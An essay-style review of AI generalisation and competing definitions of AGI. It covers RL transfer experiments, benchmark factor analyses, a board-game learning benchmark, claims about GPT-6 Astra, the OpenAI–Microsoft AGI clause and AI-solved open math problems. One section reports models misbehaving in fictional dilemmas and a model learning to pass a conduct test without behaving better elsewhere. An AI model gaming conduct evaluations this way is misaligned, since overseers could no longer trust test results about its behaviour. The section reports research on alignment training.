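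The benefits of reinforcement learning also vary between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every other kind of task. Training the models to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions harmed Gemma on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen kept or improved some of its skills, possibly because the solutions suited it better.

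Cheng and colleagues attribute these differences to the strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen's answers before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three strategies, including a quick method called binary search, while the trained model used binary search every time. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have used such strategies occasionally, because one it used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

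In their simplified mathematical model, training leaves only the strategies that it favours most and keeps the original model's relative preferences among them. For a new problem, this gives

chance of choosing a strategy that works = (original probability of favoured strategies that work) / (original probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training then favours A and B equally until the model stops choosing C. Its chance of success rises from 50% to 62.5% (50/80) on a new problem that only A solves, but falls from 20% to zero on one that only C solves. The same training can help with one unfamiliar task and harm another, and good results in mathematics do not predict which will happen.

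The model can also explain a common pattern in their tests, especially in mathematics. After training, the language models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 1,024 attempts, because they had nearly stopped using some rare strategies that occasionally worked. One exception was BoxNet, a planning task, where Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

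How much training in one subject helps with another also depends on the subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Training in any of the four improved its mathematics, and training in the other subjects helped somewhat with science. Its logic and puzzle-solving improved mainly when it trained on those subjects. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a similar pattern and links it to pretraining data, which contain a lot of mathematics, code and science but less abstract logic. The survey suggests that later training in the common subjects mostly brings out what the model already knows.

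Transfer is therefore real but unreliable. It can make a general system cheaper to build than a set of unrelated specialists, but developers cannot count on training in mathematics to improve performance in every other subject. The experiments also support Goldfeder and colleagues' claim about interference, since training on one subject sometimes damaged performance in others. However, the training method made a large difference, so the experiments do not show that this damage is unavoidable.

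### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, explained this pattern. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between two of the benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A benchmark's correlation with the common factor, called its loading, averaged 0.81. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that the factor accounts for, so this one factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Ilić and Gignac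 interpreted the factor as general achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

Later studies also found a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis put the figure at about half. Epoch AI's page on benchmark correlations also reports that model rankings had a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. The small difference suggests that a model's overall ability matters more than its special strengths.

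Part of this agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2019 model will lose to a 2025 model on almost any test, so including both makes all the tests appear to measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore analysed models from different periods separately, using four benchmarks. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A second factor then seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from broad recall.

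The drop is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because the first figure is based on eight models and the second on only four. With four models, the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated, and it will usually account for more. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor. Other researchers had already disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that are not varied enough.

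Even a strong factor does not show that skills carry over from one task to another. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Similarly, decathletes who train for all ten events might improve at every one, even if practice in one event did nothing for the others.

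Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a weaker second factor, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it did well at carrying out tasks with software and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic had concentrated on software tasks. This suggests that skill in those tasks did not automatically bring exceptional skill in mathematics, but the second factor was only borderline statistically significant.

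Training experiments are better at distinguishing whether one ability governs every skill or the links between skills are purely contingent, because researchers change one kind of training and observe what happens to other skills. The results suggest that the truth is in between. Mathematics training often helps with science, which purely contingent links would not explain, but it can leave logic unchanged or make programming worse, which would be strange if one ability governed everything.

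Generality may not require a single underlying ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines general intelligence as success at many different goals in many different settings. By that definition, a system with a thousand separate skills could be general, but it would be a poor candidate for SAI if it learned new skills slowly.

### Do models generalise far worse than people?

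In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. He wanted to explain why models scored so well on difficult tests but had much less economic effect than their scores would suggest. He gave the example of a model that fixes one programming bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

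Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that developers choose training tasks with well-known tests in mind, which would make the scores exaggerate what the models can do elsewhere.

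Sutskever accepts that evolution may partly explain why people learn some skills, such as driving, so quickly. But he argues that evolution cannot have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are recent inventions, so people must have a better general method of learning. His argument is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities for handling language, space and quantity. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company is trying to find a better way for AI to learn.

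One of the more direct tests since then is Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which had models play *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times. The game is obscure, uses cards and requires little spatial reasoning. The models could read the rules and keep notes, and were told that only their last games would count. They showed no clear improvement, and all remained far below an experienced player's score of 20 out of 21 objectives.

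The models handled the game's main danger badly. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and played fewer than eight rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although they could use most of their games to experiment. With a guide written by an experienced player, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

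These results supported Sutskever's claim, but newer models have weakened the evidence. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI also paid 15 people to learn the game, and 13 continued. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models' average scores have exceeded the human median, and a few of their scores have matched the best player's.

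Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning about the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick.

A newer model may score higher in the game partly because it plays better from the start, so the comparison of ten games with two is more informative than high scores alone. Epoch AI could not measure people in the same way, because nobody can learn a game twice from the beginning. It instead compared each person's last games with their first, which may exaggerate human learning if people treated their first games as practice. Generality Labs, which audited the test in July, also thought the arrangements for memory and notes made models look worse at learning than they were.

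Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also evidence against a very strong version of Sutskever's claim, though those games are simple and the model had already trained on far more text than any person reads in a lifetime. Robots still struggle with objects unlike those in their training. Current models can therefore learn some new tasks from limited practice, as Sutskever's bright student would, but they have not matched people's ability to do so across everyday life.

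### Does good conduct carry over?

Developers also train models to behave as intended, which they call alignment training. They need this behaviour to generalise to new situations, because they cannot train a model on every situation in which it might deceive someone or exceed its authority.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the model itself behaved in fictional dilemmas. Its rate of misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting under pressure. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, or on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), also helped.

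Training on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits. This resembles Sutskever's example of a student who practises only for the competition. The result suggests that a model can learn to pass a test of conduct without behaving better elsewhere, and that training on reasons and varied examples may generalise better than training on correct answers to familiar cases.

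Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods can carry over is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens in practice.

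The problem is especially important for SAI because a system that keeps learning new jobs will keep meeting situations that its alignment training did not cover, and learning a job may itself change how the system behaves. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, training a model to imitate solutions to mathematics problems made it much worse at following instructions, although the training was not meant to have that effect.

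## Which definitions of AGI could be shown true or false?

Goldfeder and colleagues proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence partly because they think the existing definitions of AGI fail. A definition is a decision about how to use a word, so no experiment can prove it false. An experiment can only test a claim that a system meets the definition, or will meet it by a certain date. Most definitions of AGI leave out information needed to test such a claim.

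### What a testable claim needs

Someone testing the claim that an AI system is better than people at office work needs a list of tasks, or a rule for choosing them, that nobody can change after seeing the results. They also need to know which people to compare the system with. A mediocre system would beat the average adult at preparing a company's tax return but lose to most accountants.

The claim must also specify how much time, data and help the system is allowed. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another, so its score means little unless the harness is also reported.

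The required success rate can matter just as much. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), GPT-6 could work independently for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Someone who calls the model "highly autonomous" has to say which success rate they mean.

Finally, anyone making a claim about AGI must state what result would refute it, so a forecast needs a deadline. The claim should also refer to a single system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Astra then helped to formalise and check the proof. Someone who credits Astra with the discovery is combining the abilities of two systems.

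One claim that meets all these conditions is that, by the end of 2028, a single commercially available system will do at least 800 out of 1,000 office tasks as well as the median person with five years' experience. Testers would draw the tasks at random from a published list and give the system and the people the same files, software and deadlines. Experts would mark the work without knowing whether a person or the system had done it. If no system reached 800 by the deadline, the claim would be false. Critics could still object that the list was a poor sample of office work, but they could not dispute whether the forecast had come true.

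Small differences in wording can also change forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites a survey of experts in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Two axes and three criteria

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. One is whether a system must already be able to do certain tasks or only be able to learn them. The other is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The definition in OpenAI's charter, for instance, requires a system to do important things that people can do, while Chollet's requires it to be able to learn things that people can learn.

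Doing and learning overlap, because learning can itself be one of the tasks. A test of office work could include a morning spent learning unfamiliar software. Fast learners would then score better under a definition based on performance too.

They also set three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, so that a real system could meet it. It must be consistent, so that a definition that claims to be general is general in a meaningful way. And it must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. They conclude that every definition they examine fails at least one criterion.

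| Definition | Verdict | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of a well-educated adult | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
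| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | No system with finite resources could perform so well at so much |
| Legg and Hutter: success across all computable environments | Not feasible | The range of environments is too vast |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The charter's wording appears twice in their table. In one row they attribute it to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent, and in another they attribute it to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess. They explain that some definitions fail in several ways and that they list only one failure for each, so the two verdicts are compatible. However, readers cannot use the table to compare definitions, because it does not show which criteria each one passes.

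### Is it a contradiction to call people general?

Half of the failures in the table are failures of consistency, which depend on what "general" means. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness, but only in people. Its name is not a contradiction, because "general" means broad within some understood range. Chollet uses the word in the same way, so he is consistent when he says that people can learn a wide range of things but not everything.

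The objection is therefore to the name, and a system called "human-level AI" would have to pass the same tests. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that the name may lead researchers to aim too low, but this concerns which goal to choose, not whether anyone can test for it.

A definition of AGI doesn't have to be achievable to be testable, either. An impossible standard is a poor goal for engineers, but a claim to have met it can still be refuted, just as it is easy to test and refute the claim that someone has built a perpetual-motion machine. Their case against Morris and colleagues is also weak as it stands. They argue that a system that divides its energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each one, but Morris and colleagues ask only for a wide range of tasks, which can be finite.

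Only the last criterion is about testing. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody can test a system on every kind of paid work, but testers can estimate the share of tasks it can do from a random sample, as pollsters do with the opinions of millions of people. By the formula for a single rule fixed in advance, a sample of 1,000 tasks gives that share to within 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The difficult part is agreeing on the list of tasks to sample from.

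Their own definition is no better on this point. A system counts as SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, but they set no time limit for adapting. If a system has not learned to cook after a year, its developers can always reply that it needs another year. The claim that a system is SAI can be refuted only once someone specifies how quickly it must adapt.

### Most economically valuable work

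In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Work that people already pay for is a natural source of tasks for testing this definition, but nearly every word in it needs a more precise meaning first.

"Most" could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages. Suppose desk work takes up 40% of all working hours and earns 55% of all wages. A system that outperforms people at every desk job and can do nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours. The charter also doesn't say whether "humans" are average adults or people trained for the job. It doesn't exclude physical work, so if physical work makes up most of the total, a system without a capable robot body can't qualify.

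The economic value of work also changes. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines cannot do. A system could therefore take over most of the work people were paid for in 2018 and still not outperform them at most of the work they are paid for in 2028. Economists handle a similar problem when they measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. A tester could likewise use a fixed set of jobs and wages from a particular year.

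The closest existing measure is GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. It could support a claim about those tasks, but it would not by itself show that a system can hold down a job, which also involves deciding what to do next and dealing with the consequences of earlier mistakes. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, since many new shops run by people also lose money, but it illustrates the kind of long-running test needed to judge whether a system is "highly autonomous".

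### Everything the human mind can do

The claim that a system is AGI is easier to refute under Hassabis's definition than under OpenAI's. Hassabis's definition, as given in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, so a system that lacks even one of them is not AGI. Confirming that a system is AGI is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of these capabilities.

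Hassabis's earlier wording, "pretty much any cognitive task", is looser because "pretty much" allows exceptions. When someone finds a failure, a defender can say that it is one of them. The claim could be tested if Hassabis said how many exceptions he would allow.

The two wordings also do not specify which humans they refer to. Hassabis wants a system that can produce breakthrough conjectures, a standard that very few people meet. Shane Legg, who works with him, uses a lower standard. In a podcast that StationLM's *Google DeepMind* summarises, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". A system could meet this standard without making a scientific discovery. Legg's definition specifies typical people as the comparison group, but not the tasks or what share of them a system may fail.

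Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggests an informal test of Astra, which is to look for trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and it cannot. He told Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he would be very surprised if nobody could find any. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra has every human cognitive ability, and several might refute a claim of minimal AGI. They would not affect a claim under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work.

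### Levels instead of a finishing line

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace a single threshold for AGI with levels. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists them as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso one the 99th. The scheme grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be rated Superhuman as a narrow system while a chatbot is rated Emerging as a general one.

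Unlike most definitions, these levels specify a comparison group and a pass mark. They also avoid the argument over whether a system that is better than most people at some things and worse at others counts as AGI. Morris and colleagues included learning new skills among the tasks, so their definition covers what a system can learn as well as what it can already do.

However, as Scientific American points out, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to measure human skill. Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research". Two testers could therefore put the same model at different levels without either making a mistake. The framework could support a testable claim only after someone adds a list of tasks.

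### Ten abilities, ten points each

The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and the paper adapts tests of ten broad abilities to AI. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100, and a score of 100% means AGI.

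| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

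The tests are often easy for people. For example, one might test long-term memory by asking a model about the ending of a story it saw the day before. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a form of amnesia that developers partly hide by giving models very long inputs or letting them search documents. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these can create an illusion of generality.

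The equal weights are the easiest part to criticise. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, literacy and mathematics each counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also recommend publishing all ten scores because the total can be misleading: a system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory would be badly impaired.

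*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80% and its geometric mean is 6.3%. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the 6.3% implies that the calculation replaced the zero with a tiny number, about one millionth. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 40%. GPT-5's overall score would be about 15% with the first substitute and 39% with the second. A geometric mean properly reflects severe weaknesses, but its value here depends mostly on the arbitrary choice of a substitute for zero.

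Neither the weights nor the kind of average affects the test for AGI itself, because a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks for every ability. The weights do matter for claims about partial progress, such as that a system is 57% of the way to AGI.

Other difficulties affect whether a system qualifies as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available and developers cannot train for one dataset. They accept that different testers may therefore give the same system different scores. They also say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, so many well-educated adults might not reach it. Giving all the tests to a group of graduates would show how far the pass mark is from the definition.

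The score also gives little weight to what Chollet considers the essence of intelligence. It counts the ARC puzzles as part of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points. Full marks in that category would have raised the model's total only to 60%.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

People who say AGI already exists often rely on a definition their critics reject. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the claim in 2023, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality needs no minimum level of skill, he is right that AGI arrived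 years ago. The claim would be false under Hassabis's definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has human-level intelligence, based on its conversation and expert work. They did not require a system to learn efficiently, run a business or move about. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article when they argue that language alone is not enough, and point to the "coffee test" attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. This physical task is a questionable test of intelligence, since a paralysed person would fail it. A fairer version would let the machine tell someone else how to make the coffee.

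When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit. In another interview he said he personally thought "we're there". These remarks express a judgement, but they don't define AGI in a way that could be tested.

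Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right. Nvidia also profits from enthusiasm about AI, which doesn't make the claim false but is a reason to want independent evidence.

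Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They regard success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. With a pass mark and a deadline, this test is far more testable than Huang's post. But the tasks include making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI, and notes that Marcus had earlier helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Few if any people could do eight of the ten, so a system that failed might still have the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

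Other critics had different requirements. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, which is close to Chollet's view. Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system that could do what Goertzel can do would more than meet Legg's minimal standard.

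Huxiu argues that the disagreement over AGI proves it has not arrived, because the dispute would end if a system had crossed the threshold. This follows only if everyone has the same threshold in mind. People who define AGI by efficient learning and people who define it by paid work could still disagree about whether a system qualifies, even if they knew everything it could do.

### GPT-6 Astra under four definitions

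The evidence on Astra gives different results under different definitions, and in most cases a crucial measurement is missing.

| Definition | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 72.6% on computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0; 41.4% on AutomationBench; no GDPval score at launch | Unknown without a comparison with workers across most paid work |
| Hassabis and the DeepMind Institute | The institute's essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks | No, if Astra fails at even one of them |
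| Levels of AGI | Expert-level results in several subjects | At least Emerging; no agreed tasks for deciding whether it is Competent |
| Ten-ability score | The 2025 paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Unknown without new tests, especially of long-term memory |

Brockman's claim is hardest to defend under OpenAI's own definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company's announcement included no GDPval result, which left open whether Astra outperforms people across economically valuable work. The other results do not settle the question. For example, the model completed 72.6% of computer tasks, but that score does not show how many a trained employee would complete in the same time. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

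Under Hassabis's definition, Astra is probably not AGI. But the institute's essay, which Constantin reported soon after Astra's release, refers only to current systems in general. To firmly refute the claim that Astra is AGI, someone would have to name a particular cognitive task, show that people can do it and record Astra failing at it under fair conditions.

The ten-ability score may depend on what testers count as part of the system. According to Huxiu, the shorthand Astra invented for the ARC games disappeared after each task. A harness could save such notes and give them back to the model the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see this as another workaround, but a user who wants the model to remember yesterday's instructions might not care where they are stored.

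Chollet's definition would add a fifth verdict, but ARC Prize does not regard even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. The Levels of AGI, the ten-ability score and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the exercise shows how the verdict can vary but not which definition is best.

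### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition was the one in OpenAI's charter, and the two companies had opposite interests and could have argued about it indefinitely.

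A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test instead. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The test depended partly on a forecast, because it referred to the ability to generate profits. It also measured something other than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that products such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Conversely, an intelligent system might make no profit if its competitors were just as good.

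In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first. A panel can settle a dispute over a vague definition because the parties have agreed to accept its decision, but that decision doesn't make the definition more precise, and another panel might decide differently.

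The two companies removed the problem on 27 April 2026 by replacing the definition of AGI, which they had tried for seven years to make workable, with fixed dates. Under the amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will continue to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. Brockman could therefore welcome the AGI era in September without affecting Microsoft's rights.

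### Should researchers drop the term?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the field should give up AGI as its goal. They say the shared term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things. They also say it lets researchers put off difficult decisions about what a system is for, because a "general" system is supposedly for everything. They want researchers to pursue multiple goals that are more specific, and to involve a wider range of disciplines and communities in choosing them.

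Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This example shows that one mind may not be best at everything, though children and adults can both do a wide range of things.

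Hendrycks and colleagues list several more specific kinds of AI that could matter greatly and might come before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without people, and "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. A government worried about runaway progress needs to know about Recursive AI, and one worried about unemployment needs to know about Replacement AI, but neither has to wait for agreement about AGI. These terms also need tasks and pass marks, but they at least make clear what a tester should look for.

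AGI may still be worth keeping as a loose name, because people need a word for the ambition to build broad, humanlike systems. "Artificial intelligence" has never had an agreed definition either, yet it has been a useful name for a field since 1956. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that researchers can work on the safety of a particular system without deciding whether it is AGI. Replacing AGI with SAI would not end the disagreements, because SAI's central term, "utility", is undefined.

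A loosely defined term does more harm in a law or a contract, where rights depend on whether a system qualifies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions of AGI. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. In its original arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI had written the public definition of AGI and stood to gain from declaring that it had been met. Legislators could avoid this conflict of interest by naming the ability that concerns them, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and having an independent body test for it.

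## Do solved open problems count as useful generalisation?

An open problem in mathematics is a precise question that nobody has answered, so a model cannot have read the answer unless it is unnoticed in an old paper. Mathematicians also chose these problems before AI could solve them, so the problems were not judged important just because an AI system solved them. Solving one therefore comes closer than most test results to showing that a model can transfer its training to useful new challenges. In 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers, and mathematicians disagree about how new the proofs are and what they are good for.

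However, only the answer to an open problem is sure to be new. The training data may contain decades of partial results, failed attempts and experts' opinions about which methods might work. The most famous problems usually have the most of this material.

### The record of 2026

In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

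AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a half-life of about 100 years for notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia, meaning that mathematicians settled half of them within about a century. At that historical rate, they would solve about one of 100 open problems every 17 months, or an average of 0.35 in six months. The two lists differ, but no plausible choice of list would eliminate a roughly ninetyfold gap.

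The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. By the paper's count, the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions amount to about 6% of the problems it attempted. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). That leaves little room for a harness to do the adapting, but a prompt that suggests a method supplies part of the solution, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

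The figures do not support the idea that AI's successes come mainly from finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and a computer can search through far more candidates than a person can. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

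Counting mentions favours problems with a large literature, which are also the ones models have had the most to read about. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. The October release included proofs about 90 of its 500 problems. One weakness of this ranking is that it gives the most weight to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competing to solve the problems.

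### How new were the ideas?

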